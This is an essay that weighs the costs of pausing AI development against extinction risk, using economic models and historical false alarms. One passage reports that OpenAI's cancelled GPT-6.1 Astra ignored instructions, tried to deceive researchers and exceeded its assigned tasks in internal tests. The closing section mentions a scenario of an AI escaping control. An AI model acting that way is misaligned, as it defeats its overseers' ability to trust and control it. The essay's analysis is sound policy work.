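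If present harms could accumulate into a catastrophe, the choice between addressing them and preventing extinction becomes less stark. Someone who fears extinction has a reason to care about fraud or attacks on power grids, because a society weakened by them would cope badly with a larger crisis. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, along with regulators who monitor particular sectors and share what they learn. Müller and Spielkamp describe a similar path, in which human rights violations weaken democracies until they cannot cooperate against a serious threat. They claim that longtermists underrate such paths, but accept that this claim needs more research.

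But budgets are still limited, and a sector regulator does not do the same work as a laboratory that studies how to control superintelligence. Kasirzadeh also acknowledges that not every social harm could contribute to a catastrophe. If governments protected people only from harms that might, a tenant wrongly rejected by a faulty screening system could get no help. The accumulative view could also lead politicians to treat ordinary problems as emergencies, for example by describing every deepfake as a step toward collapse.

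### Whether present victims should have to wait

Müller and Spielkamp object to ranking causes by expected value because they believe that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. They would object even if concern about extinction had never taken money or time from present harms. By their reasoning, a person whom a biased system wrongly accuses of fraud deserves protection now, whatever the odds of a future catastrophe. Conversely, someone who gives extinction enormous weight could accept that concern about it takes resources from present harms but consider this justified.

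Deciding whose suffering comes first is also a political choice. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects to wealthy countries treating extinction as the most important risk while remaining "ignorant of actual suffering" in poorer ones. It cites online misinformation in Kenya, which was already a serious problem before today's language models.

However, respect for rights does not automatically put present harms first. Hubinger warned of extinction within a decade, and most of the people who would die are already alive. They have rights too, so the case for protecting them does not depend on counting future generations. But the fraud victim's injury is certain while the danger to everyone else is not, so even a theory based on rights needs some way to deal with probability.

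In many cases, nobody has to choose between reducing extinction risk and addressing present harms. Enforcing discrimination law takes lawyers and inspectors, few of whom would otherwise be studying superintelligence. The conflict is more serious in computer security, where the same few experts could be testing frontier models or protecting hospitals.

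## What is lost if the benefits of AI arrive later?

Slowing AI down would hurt people it could have helped, because its benefits would arrive or spread later. For example, a patient may die a year before a treatment arrives. How much people lose depends first on what a government slows.

### New models and existing ones

A pause on frontier models stops companies from building more capable systems, but hospitals, schools and firms can keep using the models they already have and finding new uses for them. A rule that slows the use of existing models, such as a long approval process for every medical application, takes away benefits that are available now. It also does little to reduce the risk from superintelligence, because existing models are not the systems that people fear might kill everyone.

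Slow adoption can reduce the harm from a pause in frontier AI development. Suppose a hospital can introduce one AI system a year and already has six waiting. A year without new models would do its patients little harm, because the staff would spend that year introducing one of the six anyway. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, many organizations are in this position.

A year's pause in frontier AI development delays benefits little where organizations can't keep up with the models they already have, but it delays them by the full year where each discovery has to go through a process of fixed length. If a drug needs eight years of trials after an AI system discovers it, discovering it a year later means patients get it a year later.

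Some measures slow both the development and the use of AI. Companies train and run their models in the same kinds of data centers, so a limit on chips or new construction would affect hospitals that use AI as well as the researchers who develop it.

### Benefits that researchers have measured

One of the best-supported benefits of AI is in breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. Screening with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results also showed that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%.

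The effect on health is less certain. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are often the dangerous ones, were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

A frontier pause would not have delayed this benefit. The AI was specialized software for reading mammograms, and the trial began enrolling women in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Strict rules on medical AI or a hospital's reluctance to change its routine could have delayed it.

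AI tutors depend more on frontier models, but the evidence for them is mixed. In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of lessons in which teachers used Google's Gemini tutor raised math scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress there, according to *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026). The strongest students gained most. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where Khan Academy's exercises produced small gains with or without an AI tutor, but students seldom used the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course at an American university and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

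A pause could have delayed the gains in Sierra Leone. In March 2023 an open letter asked companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Google released Gemini that December, so the pause might have delayed the tutor by up to half a year. In Tennessee, a better model would have made little difference to students who rarely opened the tutor. A pause that began in 2026 would have left all of these tutors in place.

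These trials can't measure the largest possible loss from a pause, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to cancel a model in September 2026 shows what is lost in a very short delay. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra early that month and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. People expected the new model to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. In internal tests, however, it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

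GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. The canceled model would have come out in October, so customers waited two to seven weeks longer for an improvement on GPT-6 Astra, which they could use in the meantime. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the cancellation also delayed GPT-6.2.

Even if OpenAI's researchers were too cautious, the public probably lost very little. The faults would also have made the model less valuable, since a customer can't safely leave a system unsupervised if it lies about its work. But this was an easy case because the company had test results for a particular model and could offer a replacement within weeks. An industry-wide pause of a year or more would delay several generations of models, including ones without such faults.

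### How many lives a year of delay could cost

About 170,000 people die every day, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). That is 62 million a year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, a pause that delays it by one year would lead to 6.2 million additional deaths.

An extinction risk of 0.076% also amounts to 6.2 million deaths on average (0.076% of 8.2 billion people). So a one-year pause saves more lives than are lost to the delay if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.08 percentage points. The last column of the table compares this threshold with the 5% median estimate from the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

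| Share of deaths that AI would prevent | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Reduction in extinction risk that would make up for them | Share of a 5% risk that the pause must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.62 million | 0.008 percentage points | 0.15% |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 0.08 percentage points | 1.5% |
| 100% | 62 million | 0.76 percentage points | 15% |

These thresholds are low for someone who accepts the 5% estimate, though a pause that other countries ignored might not meet them. If the danger is imaginary, a pause removes no risk, and the lives are still lost.

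To prevent a tenth of all deaths, AI would have to do the equivalent of preventing more than half of the roughly 10 million cancer deaths each year, in poor countries as well as rich ones. Even Bostrom, who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases, doubts that systems just short of human level would quickly reduce death rates, because new treatments need long trials and then take years to reach most of the world.

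The calculation also counts every death equally, although most people who die in a given year are old and extinction would kill children too. If each death that AI prevented added 10 years of life, and extinction took 40 years from the average person, the break-even point for preventing a tenth of deaths would fall from 0.08 to about 0.02 percentage points. But if AI could reverse aging, a person who died during the pause would lose as many future years as anyone else, and the original figure would be about right.

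The calculation leaves out cases where AI could relieve illness or poverty without preventing a death, and including them would make delay look worse. It also leaves out future generations, which matter far more to the result.

### The assumption that reverses the conclusion

Bostrom first examined what is lost through delay more than twenty years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The paper begins with what looks like an argument for the fastest possible progress. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If a future civilization could support 10¹⁰ people around each star, it would have 10²³ people at a time. Each century of delay in settling these stars would lose about 10²³ possible lives, or more than ten trillion a second.

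Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny part of the time that extinction would. If people could use the stars for a billion years, a 1% chance of extinction would be as bad as a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom therefore concludes that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety before speed. By this reasoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by even a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

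The 2026 paper reaches nearly the opposite conclusion because it counts only people alive now. On this "person-affecting" view, extinction is bad for the people it kills, but nobody is harmed by never being born. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die immediately from an operation but will eventually die of the disease without it.

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, with the same low death rate, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately would increase their average remaining life as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%.

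Bostrom had not changed his mind between the papers. He had already pointed out in 2003 that a person-affecting view would put more weight on speed, since people alive today would benefit only if they survived until the new technology arrived. The conclusion reverses if lives that have not begun don't count, and how far it reverses depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit in the simple calculation would fall from 97% to 33%.

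The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. Governments can also wait while researchers make AI safer, and Bostrom works out how long this would be worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and let safety work reduce that chance at a continuous rate *s*. People die at a yearly rate *m* before the launch and a much lower rate *n* after a successful one. The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is

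*t* = (1 / *s*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *s*) / (*m* − *n*)]

or zero if this is negative. Roughly, it pays to wait as long as another year of safety work removes more risk than people would face from dying of ordinary causes in that year. With Bostrom's values for *m* (2.5%) and *n* (0.07%), the formula gives the following waits.

| Chance of disaster if launched today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Falls by 10% a year | Falls by 50% a year | Falls by 90% a year |
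|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

If safety work is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. If safety work is very fast, a short wait is enough.

Bostrom overstates the harm of waiting by assuming that 2.5% of people die each year. He gets this rate by dividing 1 by the 40 years that people have left, as if everyone had the same chance of dying each year. The actual rate is 0.76%, because most deaths come late in life. At that rate, the wait in the middle of the table, for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, rises from 8 months to about 11 years. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but even at 1% a year the wait is more than 8 years. So the person-affecting case for speed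 is much weaker than it appears from Bostrom's figures.

In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research will speed up once human-level AI exists, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it in their work. The best plan is then often to develop AI quickly and pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. This supports a late pause much more than an early one. Bostrom also notes that a pause could backfire. For example, it might push the work into secret military programs, or chips might keep improving during the pause and cause a more dangerous jump in AI capabilities when it ends.

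### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as a case for AI accelerationism and calls that position "abhorrent". Another critic predicted in an online discussion of the paper that people would quote its surgery comparison in favor of faster AI and forget the qualifications. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view was only one element of a more plausible moral view. According to the paper's introductory note, the best timing overall would also depend on how to minimize existential risk, a question the paper leaves out.

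A 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 10% of people result in the same number of deaths on average, but many people think the first is much worse, because nobody would be left to recover or have children. Comparing 6.2 million deaths with 0.08 percentage points of extinction risk by their averages also leaves out this difference.

The patient in Bostrom's comparison agrees to the operation, but a single launch date for advanced AI would impose a gamble on many people who would rather wait. As Bostrom acknowledges, old and sick people have more reason to hurry than healthy children do.

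### How much risk economic growth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers money as well as lives. He supposes that AI makes people's consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year. He invented those two numbers, but not the value Americans place on a year of life, which is about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

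Another year of AI therefore brings a gain worth 10% of consumption and a loss worth 1% × 6, or 6%. People should keep using AI until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their consumption. When they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them, measured by a number called gamma (γ).

If γ is 1, each doubling of income is equally valuable, and people should continue for 40 years. By then they would be 55 times richer but would have faced a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, extra money loses its value faster, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have faced a 4% risk. The result is also very sensitive to the yearly risk. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the loss from the first year's risk is 12% and the gain is only 10%, so they should never start.

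In a second model, people accept a one-time risk of extinction at the start in return for faster growth and perhaps longer lives. The table shows the largest risk that would be worth taking.

| γ | Growth rises from 2% to 10% a year | Growth rises and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The main result is that, when γ is 2 or more, people would accept far more danger to live longer than to become richer, as the two columns show. At those values, there is a limit to how much money can improve a life, so even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1% (γ = 2) or 2.6% (γ = 3). Longer life has no such limit in the model, and halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The case against delay therefore rests much more on medicine than on economic growth.

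People would also disagree about how much risk to accept for AI's benefits. Jones told SIEPR, in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. People in poor countries might also accept more risk, because extra income is worth more to them.

Jones leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, and acknowledges that waiting could be better. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds pauses to the model. Houlden later found an error in the code, and the corrected version shows that a pause is sometimes the best choice. Spending on safety could reduce the danger without much delay. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that in most of its scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year would be justified even if future generations were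 given no weight.

### Which false alarm would be expensive

Jones points out that the benefits and dangers of AI probably go together, because a system able to transform medicine and the economy is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity. We would therefore lose less by delaying AI if the alarm is wrong because AI never becomes that powerful than if it is wrong because powerful AI turns out to be safe.

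If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that superintelligence is an incoherent idea, a pause would be unnecessary, but it would delay only ordinary improvements that spread slowly anyway. Critics who dismiss superintelligence therefore cannot count the cures or 1,400-year lives it might provide among the losses from a pause.

If superintelligence was possible, near and safe, and governments paused its development anyway, the loss would be enormous. Up to 62 million people would die because of a one-year pause, and billions because of a pause of several decades. Bostrom fears that a short pause could become permanent if the people in charge always had a reason to wait longer. An expiry date would limit that danger, although a government could still renew the pause.

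## What have past false alarms cost?

Estimates of what a false alarm about AI would cost depend largely on assumptions about technology that does not exist yet. Earlier alarms about health, energy and computers are documented, and researchers have tried to count how many were false and estimate what the false ones cost.

### How common false alarms are

The European Environment Agency has published two collections of case studies on early warnings. Most of the case studies describe dangers, such as asbestos, that governments took seriously too late. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which Hansen and Tickner wrote for the second collection in 2013, investigates the opposite mistake. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities and think tanks, and gathered 88 cases that somebody had described as overregulation.

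A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected danger, for example with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that danger. Only four cases met both conditions.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
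| No government acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one danger could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms, over the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a corn disease, led to mild responses. Saccharin got a warning label, regulators were slow to approve irradiation, and the US Department of Agriculture decided on extra corn planting in 1971. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced and no reason to avoid precautions.

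Their count does not support such a broad conclusion, because the 88 cases are all accusations of overregulation. "Four out of 88" is the share of those accusations that Hansen and Tickner upheld, and it does not measure how often warnings turn out to be false. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticized an earlier version of the review for labeling highly uncertain risks "real", for instance by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, objected on Cambridge Network that "high confidence" was the reviewers' subjective judgment. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and published the full list so others could try.

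Alan Mazur of Syracuse University used a different method and got a much higher figure. He examined 31 public warnings about health and technology from 1948 to 1971, whether or not a government had acted on them, and judged 13 (42%) mistaken, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. Warnings that came from ordinary research at scientific institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. The amount of news coverage a warning received was unrelated to whether it was true. Warnings about AI are hard to sort this way because they come from university scientists, campaigners, politicians and company heads at once.

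### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976 a new flu virus spread among more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one soldier died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. Officials had to decide quickly because of how vaccine was made, as Sencer and Millar (2006) explain in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. Manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilized hens' eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. If they slaughtered their roosters as usual, they could not start again for several months.

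One member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. Some officials who privately considered storing the vaccine thought distribution would then take too long. In March, President Ford met a group of leading experts, many of whom felt it was "better to be safe than sorry", and asked Congress for money to vaccinate the whole country.

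The 1976 swine flu program vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. Swine flu did not return, but some vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Officials suspended the program on December 16. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) reports 532 patients with the syndrome who had recently been vaccinated. It estimates the added risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which implies roughly 400 extra cases. *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response* puts the number of reported deaths at 25.

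According to Hansen and Tickner, the federal government spent over $100 million on the program and the states about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and compensation and legal costs probably came to another $100 million, bringing the total to about $225 million.

Even so, the decision may have been reasonable. The 1968 flu pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the economy $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have averted half of a similar loss, spending $225 million was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above about 11%. Counting only deaths, the threshold was about 0.15% (25 deaths against 16,500 averted). Sencer and Millar still argue that it is better to overreact than to do too little when lives are at stake, but they are hardly neutral, since Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control, recommended the program, and lost his job after it failed.

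Officials' conduct in the months after the decision is harder to defend. No new outbreak appeared. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed minor symptoms. Sencer said officials reconsidered the program three times, but they had set no dates for formal reviews. Congress's auditors later recommended setting them. The program did have a good system for detecting side effects, which brought the program to an end.

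### Nuclear power after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The danger there was real, but the wider alarm about reactors elsewhere was doubtful. Japan shut down all its nuclear plants. Germany had planned since 2000 to abandon nuclear power and had recently postponed the date, but after the accident it returned to a faster schedule.

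In both countries, fossil fuels replaced much of the lost electricity. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi) found that electricity prices rose in Japan, people used less energy, and more of them died in very cold weather. In a brief on an earlier version of the research, Neidell and colleagues (2020) extrapolated from the places they studied to the whole country and estimated that these deaths probably outnumbered those from the accident within four years.

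The evacuation also caused an estimated 1,232 deaths, according to the same brief, compared with a projected 130 from radiation. But radiation might have killed more people if nobody had left, so these figures do not show that everyone should have stayed.

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the phase-out cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the benefits of the phase-out were larger. A 2019 draft gave a higher estimate of $12 billion a year, and news reports such as the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* took their death toll from that draft.

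Japan began restarting some of its reactors in 2015, and Germany closed its last ones in April 2023. Hansen and Tickner left nuclear power off their list of false alarms, partly because radioactive waste and high construction costs are reasons to oppose it even if accidents are rare. But those reasons do not make coal safer, and the retreat from nuclear power did so much harm because people replaced it with a deadlier source of energy. Few of the victims' families could have known the cause of the deaths.

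### Encryption in the 1990s

In the early 1990s the US government controlled exports of strong encryption much as it controlled weapons exports. Officials feared that criminals and foreign governments would use encryption to hide their communications. They also proposed giving the government a way to read private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan use the episode as a warning about restrictions on AI.

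Court rulings and executive action removed most of the restrictions on encryption by 2000, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking. Nobody has a reliable total of the controls' cost. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, predicted that they would cost the US economy $35 billion to $96 billion over five years, but it made this forecast during the dispute.

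One cost of the rules appeared long after they ended. To comply with them, software makers had built in a deliberately weak form of encryption for foreign customers, and many never removed it. In 2015 researchers discovered an attack called FREAK that could force a secure connection to use the weak form. An attacker could then break the key in about seven hours for roughly $100 of rented computing. More than a third of the web servers that browsers trusted were vulnerable.

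The original fear had some basis, since criminals do use encryption and police still complain about it. The controls failed mainly because programmers outside the United States could write strong encryption themselves. The case is therefore better evidence that restrictions can be ineffective than that the danger was imaginary.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released only a small version. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

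Delaying the release of the full GPT-2 model gave little protection. In August, two computer science graduates from Brown University published their own replica of it, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10, the full model scored 6.91 and the version that had been public since May scored 6.07.

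The cost was also small. Outside researchers waited nine months for the full version of GPT-2 and could study smaller versions in the meantime. Many of them accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and critics of later warnings still bring up the episode, partly because Amodei worked on the model.

OpenAI at first held back the full GPT-2 model in 2019, partly for fear that people would use it to generate misleading news, and that kind of misuse did come later. By May 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, had identified more than 1,200 unreliable news sites written by AI with little human oversight. Holding back GPT-2 could not have prevented these sites, because they used much better models that came later.

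### Covid-19

People who disagree about AI also disagree about what the pandemic taught. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, uses the pandemic as shorthand for overreaction and argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI's dangers. Roger Bate argues more fully, in Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, that governments that act to prevent a catastrophe become worse at correcting their mistakes because they can describe each failure as necessary.

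Schools provide some of the best evidence of the harm that pandemic measures did. In 2023, Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found that students had lost about 35% of a normal school year's learning. Closures probably caused much of this, although illness and family hardship also disrupted learning. Some American school districts stayed closed for about a year, long after schools in much of Europe had reopened.

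People who hold the opposite view point to deaths in the first weeks. Britain's official Covid-19 inquiry reported in November 2025 that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. That estimate comes from a model that assumes people would have followed the rules equally well a week earlier.

A government can act too late in an emergency and then keep some measures too long. Britain's Covid inquiry concluded that if the country had introduced milder restrictions sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. Both supporters of early action on AI and opponents of drastic measures can cite this finding, since it favors acting early with modest measures.

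### When successful prevention looks like a false alarm

CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* lists Covid-19 among panics that proved wrong. A pundit had warned in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, and Covid-19 caused 7 million confirmed deaths in three years. But the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million deaths above the normal level in 2020 and 2021 alone, and modelers have estimated that vaccines prevented more than 14 million deaths in their first year. The pundit's warning was therefore much closer to the truth than the list suggests.

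The standard example is the year-2000 computer bug. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Engineers feared failures in banks, power stations and hospitals. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs, and January 1, 2000 passed with few serious failures.

After New Year's Day 2000 passed quietly, some people concluded that the Y2K repairs had worked, and others that the danger had been a myth. The quiet day fits both explanations, so a better test is to compare places that prepared with places that did little. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent far less than the United States, but they also had few serious problems. The economist John Quiggin used evidence like this to argue that much of the spending was unnecessary.

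The comparison is imperfect, because countries that did little still received corrected software from international suppliers, and some of them depended less on computers. Missed faults could also do harm. In Sheffield, England, a hospital system miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down syndrome. The most likely explanation is that some repairs were essential and many others could have waited until something broke.

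A slowdown in AI would create the same ambiguity. If no catastrophe followed, one side would credit the slowdown and the other would call it pointless. Tests of the systems companies held back would be better evidence than the absence of a disaster. For example, OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, but people can still discuss the faults recorded in its tests.

### Whether false alarms make people ignore later ones

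A false alarm can also do harm if people stop believing warnings. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* describes an "enduring public backlash against flu vaccination". When another swine flu arrived in 2009, doctors still had to answer questions about Guillain-Barré syndrome.

The best measurements come from tornado warnings, because about three-quarters of US warnings are false alarms and the rate varies from place to place. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes in areas with different rates of recent false alarms. After adjusting for differences such as the storm's strength and the time of day, they found that a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher.

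Surveys of how people respond to false alarms give mixed results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no such link. Residents overestimated how accurate their local warnings were. People may tolerate false alarms better than forecasters fear, though Simmons and Sutter's casualty figures are a reason not to rely on that.

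Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of AI, though many forecasts about AI have been wrong. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals are still hiring radiologists. These were mistakes about how soon AI would become capable, but they give people a reason to doubt the same experts' warnings about danger.

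The public does not appear to have tuned out AI warnings so far. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, though the question covers every kind of worry and doesn't measure belief in extinction specifically. AI warnings also take longer to prove false than tornado warnings, which expire within an hour or so. Nobody can say until 2036 whether Hubinger's warning about the next decade was a false alarm.

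### How each side chooses its precedents

Skeptics tend to list panics that came to nothing. CSIS mentions a 1964 magazine article that announced an age of famine. *Beware of panic policies* (Frazier, 2026) describes a 2001 proposal to require a separate airplane seat for every infant. The rule would have raised the price of flying and led some families to drive instead, which is far more dangerous. Even if no family had switched to driving, it would have cost about $4.3 million for each year of life saved. Regulators rejected it. People who fear AI can answer with warnings that governments ignored for decades, such as those about asbestos.

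Neither list shows how likely it is that the present alarm is false. Each list's author picked cases to make a point, and even the systematic counts range from 4 in 88 to 13 in 31 because the researchers defined false alarms differently. The record also cannot include an ignored warning of human extinction that proved correct, because nobody would be left to record it. People would therefore find that humanity had always survived, whether such dangers were common or rare.

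Past cases show that some responses are harder to reverse than others. The swine flu vaccination program ended after ten weeks because officials were looking for side effects and could stop it. Germany cannot easily reopen a reactor that it has begun to dismantle, and weak encryption was still in use fifteen years after the US government dropped the rule that had required it. The effects of an AI rule could also outlast its repeal if companies redesigned their models to comply.

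## What is lost if the danger is real and is handled as routine?

Technologies can be as hard to undo as the rules that govern them. If a government treats a real danger as routine, the easier ways of preventing the harm may be gone by the time it accepts the warning.

### Why early warnings are hard to act on

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it, customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. There is time to act on a warning only if people learn about the danger before they have built too much around the technology.

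Collingridge's answer was to make choices that people can correct later, as Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He advised keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few huge ones that need specialized, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI depends on a few enormous data centers, so it does badly by this standard.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, compares the dilemma with forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds it real but less disabling than Collingridge's wording suggests. Regulators often succeeded when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new engine emitted a known pollutant. They also succeeded with nuclear power and civil aviation, where competent organizations run a limited number of facilities or standardized systems with several layers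 of protection. They had most trouble with risks that work in an unfamiliar way, depend on how people respond to an invention, or come from broad, poorly defined capabilities.

Advanced AI has all three of the difficult features. But it also has one of the features that made nuclear power manageable, because only a few companies train frontier models. Falling costs could allow many more to do so, and the chance to control the technology could then be lost even if nobody had learned anything new about the danger.

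### A century of warnings about asbestos

Asbestos is one of the best-documented cases of a warning that governments ignored. Gee and Greenberg tell its history in *Asbestos*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's first collection of studies on early warnings. Asbestos mining began in Canada in 1879, and in 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the sharp dust was injuring workers' lungs. In 1899 a London doctor examined a 33-year-old man who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. The doctor told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but nobody checked the story, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

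By 1918, American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. In 1930, a British government study found that 66% of asbestos workers employed for at least 20 years had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Britain introduced dust rules the next year but had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. Researchers linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and in 1960 to mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year. Britain and the European Union did not decide to ban all forms of asbestos until 1998 and 1999.

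At that point researchers expected asbestos to kill 250,000 to 400,000 people in the EU over the following 35 years. A Dutch study estimated that a ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared the Netherlands 34,000 of 52,600 expected victims, or about 1,200 for each year of delay, and saved 41 billion of 67 billion guilders in costs. Greenpeace commissioned the study, although the totals came from a Dutch ministry.

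Asbestos diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure, which was one reason for the delay. Factories reduced their dust in the meantime, so when researchers proved that the old conditions had been deadly, companies could reply that the new ones were safe. Nobody could disprove this for another few decades. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". AI developers can give a similar answer much faster, because they may have replaced a faulty model before outsiders finish studying it.

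The comparison with extinction is weaker in other ways. Deane had seen sick workers, while warnings about superintelligence concern systems that nobody has built. Asbestos is a closer match for present harms, such as injuries to chatbot users, because there are already victims to examine. Europe could also still ban asbestos after a century of deaths, but nobody could pass a ban after an extinction.

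### How prepared governments are

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines US readiness for three hypothetical crises: an AI system escapes control while automating AI research, a foreign power steals a powerful model, and a company releases a model that turns out to help people make biological weapons. It asks whether officials would detect the danger, warn someone with authority, and know what to do.

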